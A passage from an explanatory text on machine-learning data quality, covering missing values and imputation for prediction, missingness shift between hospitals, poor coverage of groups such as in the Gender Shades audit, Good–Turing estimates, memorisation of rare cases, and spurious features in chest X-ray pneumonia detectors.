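Real gaps tend to fall in the same rows, so the loss is usually smaller than this, but the remaining rows may be unrepresentative. A study of sepsis patients at one hospital, *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index*, dropped incomplete records and was left with 328 of 722 eligible patients, who were sicker and more likely to die. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found the same tendency among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those in a class for life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients did. Keeping only well-filled records therefore selects for sicker patients and leaves healthier ones poorly covered in the training data.

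Josse and colleagues note that deleting incomplete records need not bias regression coefficients as long as the gaps do not depend on the outcome, although it still wastes data. Deletion does not help once the model is in use, because doctors also need predictions for patients with incomplete records. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, most existing clinical models come with no instructions for missing inputs.

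### Filling gaps for statistics and for prediction

The usual alternative is imputation, which means filling each gap with a plausible value. What counts as a good filling depends on its purpose.

The purpose of statistical inference is to learn about a population, such as how strongly blood pressure is related to kidney function. Suppose half of the blood pressure readings are missing completely at random and a researcher fills the gaps with the average. The variance of the column halves, so a standard deviation of 20 falls to 14, and a true correlation of 0.6 shrinks to 0.42. The software also counts the filled values as measurements, so the margins of error it reports are too small, even when the filled values are close to the truth.

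Statisticians prefer multiple imputation, in which they fill each gap several times with random draws from the plausible values, analyse each completed table and combine the results. *Predicting missing values* (2026) likewise recommends adding noise to filled values to preserve the variability of the data.

When the goal is prediction, only the error on new patients matters. The filled-in values need not be close to the true ones, because the model can adapt during training to the method used to fill the gaps. Statisticians often use the outcome to help fill gaps in the other columns, but this is impossible for new patients, whose outcomes are not yet known.

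### When a constant is enough

Agniel and colleagues' figures for the white blood cell count can illustrate how a crude method of filling in missing values may work. Of all patients tested, 92.9% survived, compared with 94.3% of those with a normal count and about 87% of those with a low or high one. If a laboratory loses some of the results at random, the best prediction for a patient whose result is lost, without using the other columns, is a 92.9% chance of survival.

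The developer now fills every gap with the same number, say 7.4836, which is in the normal range but matches almost no real count exactly. A flexible learner, such as a decision tree with enough data, can then use this number as a code for "missing": it can separate a narrow band around 7.4836 and predict 92.9% inside the band and 94.3% on either side.

Josse and colleagues proved that filling in missing values with a constant, such as the average, is consistent, meaning that the expected error of a sufficiently flexible learner approaches the lowest achievable level as the amount of data grows. This was surprising because statisticians had long warned against filling with the average. The proof covers the case where only one column has missing values and they are missing at random given the observed data.

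They also showed how a model built for complete data can handle a missing value. The developer draws many plausible replacements, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. For a missing white blood cell count, some draws would be low, some normal and some high, and the average prediction would again be 92.9%.

*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) extended the result on constants to gaps in any number of columns, all three kinds of missingness and almost every way of filling. In the proof, complete rows with three columns are points in three-dimensional space. After filling, rows that had one gap lie on a surface, and rows that had two lie on a curve. For almost any filling method, these surfaces and curves hardly overlap, so a row's position shows which values were missing, and a powerful enough learner can apply a separate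 rule to each pattern of gaps. But 20 columns have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns, so the learner may need an enormous amount of data.

With limited data, a good filling is one that leaves an easy rule to learn. The obvious candidate is the average of the missing value among patients who match on everything observed, which is the closest guess on average. Le Morvan and colleagues showed that even this ideal filling generally leaves a rule with sudden jumps. In the example, the best prediction drops from 94.3% to 92.9% at exactly the filled value. For a single gap, the size of the jump is roughly

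jump ≈ ½ × curvature × variance of the missing value, given the observed ones

The curvature measures how sharply the relation between the column and the outcome bends. It is high for white blood cell counts, since both low and high counts are dangerous. If the relation is a straight line, the curvature is zero, so filling missing values with the ideal average does no harm.

A developer could instead choose filled-in values that keep the original prediction rule smooth, but then those values have to jump abruptly in response to some small changes in the recorded data. Le Morvan and colleagues conclude that it is better to learn how to fill in values and how to predict together. In their simulations, a neural network that did this outperformed the methods that filled in values first and predicted afterwards.

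### How much better filling helps

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how much predictions improve in practice when missing values are filled in more accurately. They took 19 tables with numerical outcomes, deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random, and combined four filling methods with three kinds of model. The methods ranged from the column average to missForest, which uses random forests to predict each column from the others. They fitted every method on the training rows only, then applied it to the test rows. Some earlier comparisons had filled training and test rows together, which leaks information, or separately, so the same kind of gap got different values in training and testing.

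Filling in missing values more accurately improved predictions only slightly. An improvement of 0.1 in the R² of the filled values typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees and was the strongest of the three models, the gain in prediction R² was at most about 0.025 times the gain in the R² of the filled values. With half of the values missing, switching from the worst to the best filling method raised the R² of the filled values by about 0.3, and so raised that of XGBoost's predictions by at most about 0.0075.

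Completely random gaps are the easiest to fill, so these gains are probably close to the most a developer can expect. When Le Morvan and Varoquaux made the chance of a gap depend on the missing value itself, the gains were smaller still. When gaps were not marked, better filling even made XGBoost slightly worse on average, because it disguised gaps that filling with the average value had left recognisable.

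### Adding a "was missing" column

A developer can record which values were missing by adding a missingness indicator for each original column. This is a extra column that contains 1 where the value was missing and 0 where it was present. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, a review of methods for clinical risk prediction, gives the example of a model that uses bilirubin level as an input. If nobody ran the test, the indicator is 1, and the model can adjust its estimate of the patient's risk.

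In a linear model, the prediction for a column with gaps then takes the form

prediction = a + b × (recorded or filled value) + c × (was missing)

The number c lets the model set a separate level for patients without the test, so it no longer matters which constant fills the gap. *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* found that indicators of missing values helped to predict deaths in intensive care, and that the indicators for frequently missing measurements helped most.

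Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that indicators also improved predictions when the gaps were completely random and unrelated to the outcome. They attribute this to indicators working as switches, which makes the jumps in the best rule easier to learn. To test this, they shuffled the indicators within each row, which preserved how many values were missing but not which ones, and the benefit disappeared. Indicators also made better filling less useful. On one table of bicycle rentals, without indicators, a simple neural network's R² rose by 0.23 for each point of improvement in the filled values. With indicators, it did not rise.

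### When another hospital orders tests differently

An indicator of whether a laboratory test was done reflects a doctor's decision, and doctors at another hospital may decide differently. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of cholesterol. A family doctor who considers a patient's heart healthy sees no reason to measure it, so a model can learn that patients without a measurement have a low risk. That rule no longer holds if the doctor learns that the model uses cholesterol and starts measuring it in everyone, or if the model moves to a clinic that measures it haphazardly.

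Groenwold simulated this with two sets of 20,000 artificial patients, one for training and one for use. About a third of the patients had the outcome. The only recorded predictor was missing for half of the training patients, mostly those at low risk. The model filled the gaps with zero and used an indicator for missing values. The c-statistic in the table is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

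| Gaps when the model is in use | c-statistic | Average error of the predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 0.699 | −0.4 points |
| No gaps | 0.663 | +10.4 points |
| A random half missing | 0.541 | −2.4 points |
| Everything missing | 0.500 | −15.1 points |

A model trained and used on complete data scored 0.663, so the informative gaps had initially helped. Once the gaps became random, patients with and without a measurement had the same average risk. But the model trained with informative gaps still overestimated the risk of patients with a measurement by about 10 points and underestimated the risk of those without one by about 15. These errors nearly cancelled out in the average, but they made the ranking of patients almost worthless.

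Multiple imputation seemed much safer, with a c-statistic of 0.663 even when a random half of the values was missing. That result is unrealistically good for practice, because the imputation used the outcome, and the artificial records contained nothing else from which to estimate the missing predictor.

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, studied the general problem of missingness shift, in which the pattern of missing values changes but the patient population and the relation between patients' true features and outcomes stay the same. If the missing values are marked, and are either completely random or depend only on columns without gaps, missingness shift is a covariate shift, so the best prediction for a given record stays the same.

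Missing values are worse when the records don't mark them as missing. At one American healthcare provider, the records showed 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, but the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had been vaccinated elsewhere, so they looked unvaccinated in the provider's records. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the meaning of "not vaccinated" in its records would change immediately.

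Zhou and colleagues proved that a linear model can do arbitrarily worse than always predicting the average outcome when the pattern of missing values changes between training and use. In one simulation, two columns held the same information, but one was nearly always blank in the training data and the other was nearly always blank in use. The linear model relied on the wrong column, and its squared error was 1.26 times that of guessing the average. A model trained on data with the new gaps had 0.18 times that error. XGBoost coped with this shift without retraining, but in another simulation its error was more than twice that of a retrained model.

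If gaps occur at random, a developer can correct for differences in how often they occur in old and new records. For example, if 40% of the old records and 20% of the new ones show a vaccination, the developer can erase half of the old vaccination entries at random and retrain the model, without knowing how many people were actually vaccinated. If the new records are more complete than the old ones, a program cannot restore the missing entries, but a formula still works for linear models.

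Zhou and colleagues tested two corrections for missingness on real records, using linear models to predict deaths at two hospitals. On patients at the first hospital, a model trained there had a c-statistic of 0.71, compared with 0.59 for one trained at the second. Both corrections lowered the second model's c-statistic further. The hospitals probably also differed in their patients, and doctors do not skip tests at random, so the drop from 0.71 to 0.59 cannot be attributed to missingness alone.

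*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* gives better evidence because it separates the measured values from the pattern of measurement. The study trained models on data from 7,762 intensive-care patients at one institution. Some models received only the measured values and their trends, while others also received the frequency and timing of the measurements. Frequency and timing carry more information than simple indicators of whether a value is missing, but they depend on the same measurement habits of staff.

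For later patients at the same institution, the extra information raised the c-statistic from 0.870 to 0.876. For 43,878 patients at 204 other hospitals, it had no clear benefit (0.819 without it and 0.818 with it), and it slightly reduced performance when every hospital counted equally. Trends in the measured values helped in both settings.

Models trained on patients from many hospitals did benefit from the timing and frequency of measurements, both at hospitals they had not seen and at the original institution. This held even when the training set was cut to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals probably mattered more than the number of patients. Randomly deleting three quarters of the measurements turned the benefit into a loss of performance. Retraining on equally sparse records restored the benefit, but the retrained models did worse on complete records.

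Keeping information about which tests doctors order, and when, may be safer than removing it. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions. A network that also learned to predict which tests doctors would order, and when, transferred better than models that ignored this information. But the change from weekdays to weekends at one institution is milder than a move to another hospital.

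*Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) reports that using the pattern of gaps lowers the best achievable error, but a shift between training and use can cancel the gain. It warns particularly about collecting extra measurements to avoid gaps in the training data, since gaps will then first appear when the model is in use. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) proposes models that avoid columns that are often blank, but notes that they too can fail if a column that was always filled in training is missing later.

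A random split into training and test data will not reveal any of this, but testing on later years may. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviewed ten studies of children in intensive care and found that none had trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones.

### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025, much of the new work on missing values has concerned tabular foundation models. Developers pretrain these models on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. Given the labelled rows of a new table, such a model predicts the label of an unlabelled row in one step, without further training. The best-known is TabPFN, and *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) notes that its second version accepts tables with missing values directly.

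*Nearly Optimal Bayesian Inference for Structural Missingness* (2026) compared PFN-Flow, a new model built for missing values, with TabPFN run on tables whose missing values were left unfilled. When values were missing completely at random, the two models performed about equally well, even on tables with more than 10% of the values missing. PFN-Flow beat the best combinations of a filling method and a conventional tree-based model on most tables.

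Other models fill the gaps themselves. *LimiX* (2025) reports that its model filled gaps better than earlier methods on tables not used in its training, in a test that hid 5% of cells at random. *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction* (2026) found that its own model, TabOrder, filled gaps most accurately when at least 40% of the values were missing, though a version with only the initial training was not competitive.

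Gaps that are not random are still much harder to fill. *Data Language Models* (2026) tested how well models fill gaps in 20 real tables under all three of Rubin's kinds of missingness. For three general language models, including the small GPT-4.1 Nano, errors were 80–90% higher when values were missing not at random than when they were missing completely at random. Errors rose far less for the paper's own model, Schema-1. These errors measure how far the filled values are from the true ones, and Le Morvan and Varoquaux's results suggest that even large differences in them would change predictions only a little.

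Developers can also prepare a model for different kinds of missing values during its initial training. *TabMosaic* (2026) hides cells in the example rows. Half of the time it chooses them completely at random, a quarter of the time the chance of hiding a cell depends on another column, and a quarter of the time it depends on the hidden value itself. The network also receives a marker for each hidden cell, like a missingness indicator.

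A model does not learn from such training how a particular hospital orders its tests. It has to infer that from the example rows, so rows from one hospital can still lead to wrong predictions for a patient at another. Adapting the model should be easier, though, because the user can replace the example rows with labelled records from the new hospital without retraining it.

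## Groups and rare cases that the training data barely cover

A training set can have hardly any records of a certain kind of person even when no cell is blank and every row is accurate and correctly labelled. Unlike a blank cell, poor coverage only shows when someone compares the dataset with the people the model will serve. The best-known evidence that poor coverage may harm a group comes from an audit of face-analysis software.

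### An audit of three face classifiers

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three online services that label a photographed face as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

In IJB-A, a collection of face photographs that a US government agency had released as geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test set for the audit from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, all countries with a high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

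| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper defines these rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of wrong answers among faces given a certain label. But the group figures for Microsoft and IBM, weighted by group size, add up to the overall figures, as ordinary error rates would.

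The European portraits tended to be sharper and vary less in pose than the African ones, so image quality might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. On these, Microsoft's program made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

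The audit could not establish the cause because the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in those data. Another possible cause is a cut-off that makes the program choose "male" in unclear cases. This would fit the results in the table, where Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men. Moving the cut-off would shift errors from women to men without any change in the training data.

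*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the programs in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The three companies' improvements show that the original errors were avoidable. But the retest used the same 1,270 portraits, so it is unclear how far the gains extend to other faces. It is also unclear whether they came from better training data.

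### How an average hides a small group

A group that makes up 2% of cases and has an error rate of 35% adds only 0.7 percentage points (0.02 × 35%) to a model's overall error rate. If the model errs on 1% of the other cases, its overall error rate is about 1.7%, which looks excellent.

Errors in a small group also have little effect on training, which usually minimises an average over all examples. Eliminating every error in the small group would lower the overall error rate by 0.7 points, slightly less than cutting the error rate for everyone else from 1% to 0.2%.

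As with the bank's loan applicants, the average error rate also depends on the mix of people. Microsoft's program erred on 6.3% of the parliamentary portraits and IBM's on 12.1%. With IJB-A's mix of people and the same error rate for each group, the figures would have been 2.2% and 5.1%.

Reporting each group separately solves this only if the test set has enough members of each. A random sample of 1,000 cases contains about 20 from a group that makes up 2%, and the 95% margin of error on a rate of 35% is about 21 points either way. Narrowing the margin to five points takes about 350 members of the group, which would require a random sample of about 17,500 cases. Seeking out members of the group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, requires far fewer cases.

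### Changing the mix of men and women

To test whether the composition of training data causes such gaps, researchers have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) did this with chest X-rays in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. Their main source was a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 diseases.

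Larrazabal and colleagues trained networks on sets of 48,568 images, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from women. The male and female images included the same number of cases of each disease, so the sets differed in their patients but not in their mix of labels. Budach and colleagues, by contrast, had varied the mix of labels and found that imbalance did little harm until it was severe. Larrazabal and colleagues repeated their experiment on 20 random splits and measured the c-statistic separately for men and women.

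Networks trained on X-rays of one sex did consistently worse on the other. Two other types of network and a second collection of X-rays gave the same result. When a sex made up 25% of the training images, average performance on it across all diseases was still significantly lower than with a balanced set.

The balanced networks did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex, although their training data included half as many images of it. Replacing three quarters of the women's images with men's, however, measurably lowered performance on women. The images of the other sex evidently helped somewhat, and a group's first few thousand images probably matter more than later ones.

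This is causal evidence that the composition of training data matters, but only for moderate imbalance. A 25% share still meant about 12,000 images, far more than a rare group would have. A program extracted the disease labels from the radiologists' reports, so some were probably wrong.

### Estimating what the data do not contain

Larrazabal and colleagues could vary the share of women because the collection recorded each patient's sex. Many kinds of case have no column of their own, and some do not occur in the data at all. A rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War estimates how much is missing, though not what:

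chance that the next example is of a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / (number of examples)

If 300 types occur exactly once in 10,000 examples, about 3% of new examples will belong to types missing from the data.

To see why, suppose the 10,000 examples arrived in random order. The last one was of a new type exactly when its type occurs once in the whole dataset. That is true of 300 examples, so the chance was 3%. The next example arrives under almost the same conditions, so its chance of being a new type is also about 3%.

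The estimate is reliable in absolute terms. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a bound of exp(−ε²n) on the probability that, with n examples, the true share of unseen types exceeds its expected value by ε or more. For three percentage points and 10,000 examples, that probability is at most about 1 in 8,000. No such general guarantee exists for the relative error. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1 only under certain assumptions about how common the types are. An estimate of 0.01% could therefore be wrong by a large factor.

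The rule also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones. If one branch of a bank never sends in its files, the estimate does not account for its customers. Duplicates also distort the estimate. If somebody copied every row of the table, no type would occur exactly once, and the estimate would be zero.

Photographs are hardly ever identical, so it is more useful to compare them by similarity than by identity. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, studied the chance that a new example resembles a value seen exactly k times. The user decides beforehand what counts as resemblance. The method estimates this chance by leaving out each example in turn and checking whether it resembles a value that occurs k times in the rest. Yi proved that the worst-case mean squared error is of order √k/n for k up to n/2, the same as when only identical values count. For values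 seen once among 10,000 examples, the typical error is at most about five percentage points.

### Why a model may have to memorise rare cases

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) treats the data as a mixture of many types, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles, and assumes that a model cannot predict a type's label without having seen an example of it. When a type occurs only once in the training data, a model can therefore get it right only by relying on that one example. Feldman argues that this explains why successful models memorise so much.

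In an example adapted from Feldman's, half of all cases belong to 5,000 uncommon types, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The other half belong to 50 million freak types, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 1,840 uncommon types and 5,000 freak types will occur exactly once.

Memorising the label of an uncommon type helps with one in 10,000 future cases, while memorising that of a freak type hardly ever helps. The model cannot distinguish the two because both have occurred once. If it memorises all 6,840, it will label an extra 18% of new cases correctly. If it memorises none because most are useless, it can only guess in those cases.

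Feldman proved a general version:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of seen-once examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average probability of a type, given that it occurred exactly once in the training data. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third most common is one-third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 types and n = 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are each the only one of their type.

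By the Good–Turing rule, about 17% of new cases will then belong to types the model has never seen. With ten equally common classes, the model will guess wrong on 90% of these cases, so the lowest achievable error is about 15%. If it also guesses on types it has seen once, its error rises by about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9).

The argument also covers some wrong labels. If a type of example occurs only once, its recorded label is the best available guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. If the type has many examples, the others reveal a wrong label, and memorising that label can do harm.

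Memorisation is unnecessary if no types have a probability near 1/n, because much more common types occur many times in the training data and much rarer ones hardly matter in use. Feldman's argument therefore depends on a long tail, in which many uncommon types together make up a substantial share of the cases.

It also explains why small groups fare worse. Feldman worked out three cases with ten classes and a Zipf distribution. The last column of the table gives the minimum increase in error when no example's memorisation score may exceed 0.5.

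| Types in the group | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Added by limiting memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

A group with a fifth as many examples as another has about six times the unavoidable error. A group with the same number of examples but five times as many types also has about six times the unavoidable error, so equal numbers of examples do not guarantee equal coverage.

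Differential privacy, a formal guarantee that no single record can change a model's behaviour much, prevents a model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a 2017 experiment in which differentially private training lowered test accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST's handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Feldman also cites experiments in which private training and shrinking a model to save memory both reduced accuracy more for smaller groups than for larger ones.

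### Testing the theory on photographs

Feldman and Zhang found that removing highly memorised images from ImageNet lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. The theory also predicts that many memorised training examples will each help with particular test examples of the same rare type. To test this, they measured influence, the change in the probability of classifying a test image correctly when a given training image is in the training set. They looked for pairs of same-class images in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence on the test image of at least 0.15.

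| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in the pairs | Of these, helped by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.3% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.9%) | 1,298 |

On CIFAR-100, they removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and retrained the network. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for almost all of the overall drop. The removed images had mainly helped the network classify the test images they were paired with, as the theory predicts.

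Part of this benefit comes from leakage between the training and test sets. Feldman and Zhang report that pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Barz and Denzler found that about 10% of CIFAR-100's test images have duplicates in the training set, so the loss of 2.5 points probably overstates what memorisation contributes on truly new photographs. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

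Most memorised examples also did not visibly help on the test set. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, and fewer than 6% of them appeared in a pair with a test image. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, likewise notes that only some memorised examples affect a test example. However, a low share is expected with a small test set, because a type of image with a probability of 1 in 50,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing among 10,000 test images.

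*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) found that networks often store a memorised example in only about five neurons or channels. It also introduced a training method that steers memorisation into chosen neurons. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on memorised examples from 100% to 3% and narrowed the generalisation gap. This doesn't refute Feldman, because a smaller gap need not mean fewer errors on new examples.

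*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* describes tasks in which any sufficiently accurate model must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear, however, whether such theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

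### Facts that occur once in training text

A language model has to learn each fact that no rule predicts, such as a person's birthday, separately. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) observes that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text mentions it often. The paper derives a lower bound on errors from the share of questions whose answer occurs exactly once in the training data.

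*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the argument, by Kalai and Vempala. It applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things actually occur. Such a model has to give some probability to facts that it has never seen, and the Good–Turing rule estimates how much. The model cannot know which of many plausible statements are the true ones, so most of that probability goes to false ones. This gives, roughly,

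rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − calibration error − small correction terms

Suppose 5% of the statements about birthdays in the training text are about people whose birthday the text mentions only once. A well-calibrated model that states birthdays as often as the text does will then get at least about 5% of them wrong, even if every statement in its training data was correct. More text of the same kind may not help much, because it also introduces new people whose birthdays it mentions only once.

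The bound does not apply to facts that follow from a rule, such as the sum of two numbers, and a model can avoid a false statement by answering "I don't know". The bound also describes an average over many facts, so it cannot be used to identify which answers are wrong.

### What reweighting can and cannot do

A common remedy for poor coverage is reweighting, which means counting each example from a scarce group many times. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training examples come from one group. If each gets a weight of 499, the group counts for as much as the other 9,980 examples together.

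Reweighting can help when a model is too simple to fit every group well. If the model applies one cut-off to everybody, training will set it to suit the majority, and giving a smaller group's examples more weight moves the cut-off towards the one that suits that group. Reweighting helps less with a large network that can fit every training example, because the network can learn a separate rule for each group with little trade-off between them.

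Reweighting adds no information, and it makes the result depend heavily on a few examples. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training examples come from a rare group and are reweighted to carry half the total weight. The effective sample size, by Kish's formula from survey statistics, falls from 10,000 to about 80, and one wrong label among the 20 carries 2.5% of the total weight instead of 0.01%.

Reweighting cannot help with types that have no training examples, because there is nothing to reweight. In Feldman's model, the labels of such types remain completely unpredictable. Reweighting also could not have helped the X-ray networks trained only on men, because their training sets contained no images of women.

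A developer can apply the Good–Turing rule within a group to estimate the share of its new cases that reweighting cannot help. Suppose the group has 200 of the 10,000 examples and 60 of the 300 types seen once. The chance that a new case is of an unseen type is 3% overall but 60/200 = 30% for members of the group. Reweighting may improve predictions for the other 70%, but the developer needs new examples from the group to improve predictions for the 30%. In Feldman's calculation, increasing a group's examples from 10,000 to 50,000 lowered its unavoidable error from 11.3% to 1.8%.

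## Irrelevant features in chest X-rays and other images

Larrazabal and colleagues varied the mix of men and women in chest X-rays that another study had used two years earlier to examine a different fault. X-rays contain traces of the machine, software and hospital that produced them, and a network can learn to predict the label from these traces.

### A pneumonia detector at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two collections: 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 20% of the patients in each collection for testing. They used a further 3,807 images, from a hospital network in Indiana, only for testing. The table gives c-statistics.

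| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The two networks trained at a single hospital each did significantly worse on patients from the other hospital than on new patients from their own. They also scored lower on the images from Indiana, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so that difference could be due to chance.

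On the combined test images from NIH and Mount Sinai, the network trained on both had a c-statistic of 0.931, far above its score on either part, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. The c-statistic is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one without, in which the pneumonia image is ranked higher, with ties counting half. In the combined test set, about 91.5% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image therefore ranks 0.915 × 0.80, or about 73%, of the pairs correctly and about 2% incorrectly. The remaining 25% are ties, so the rule scores about 0.86 without using the lungs, which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

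A network trained to recognise the source hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

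To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | c-statistic, new patients from both | c-statistic, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
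| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network appeared to be on new patients from the same two hospitals. This advantage disappeared in Indiana. It is less clear whether the shortcut also made the network worse at finding pneumonia there, because with 39 cases, the 95% intervals for the lowest Indiana score (0.552 to 0.730) and the highest (0.645 to 0.819) overlap. In the first table, the network trained on all the images from both hospitals even had the highest Indiana score, perhaps because the benefit of the extra data outweighed the effect of the shortcut.

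Part of the difference in disease rates arose because most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Another part arose because the program that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

Training and testing at a single hospital does not rule out such shortcuts. A network could distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

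Some shortcuts even work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It may then score well but miss untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

### Useless features and spurious features

A feature can be irrelevant in two ways. One is that it is useless, like the colour of the estate agency's folders, and matches the label only by chance. A model trained with useless features needs more data.

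A spurious feature, such as the metal token, predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used. More X-rays from the same two hospitals would only confirm the rule that Mount Sinai images show pneumonia, and so would a random test split.

### How many examples useless columns cost

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) shows that the learning method affects how fast the number of training examples needed grows with the number of irrelevant features.

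L1 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of a model's parameters, while L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares. Reducing a parameter from 0.1 to zero lowers the L1 sum by 0.1 but the L2 sum by only 0.01. L1 therefore tends to set the parameters of useless columns to exactly zero, whereas L2 leaves many of them small but not zero. For logistic regression with L1 regularisation, Ng proved that

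examples sufficient ∝ log(number of features)

if the number of relevant features and the required precision stay the same.

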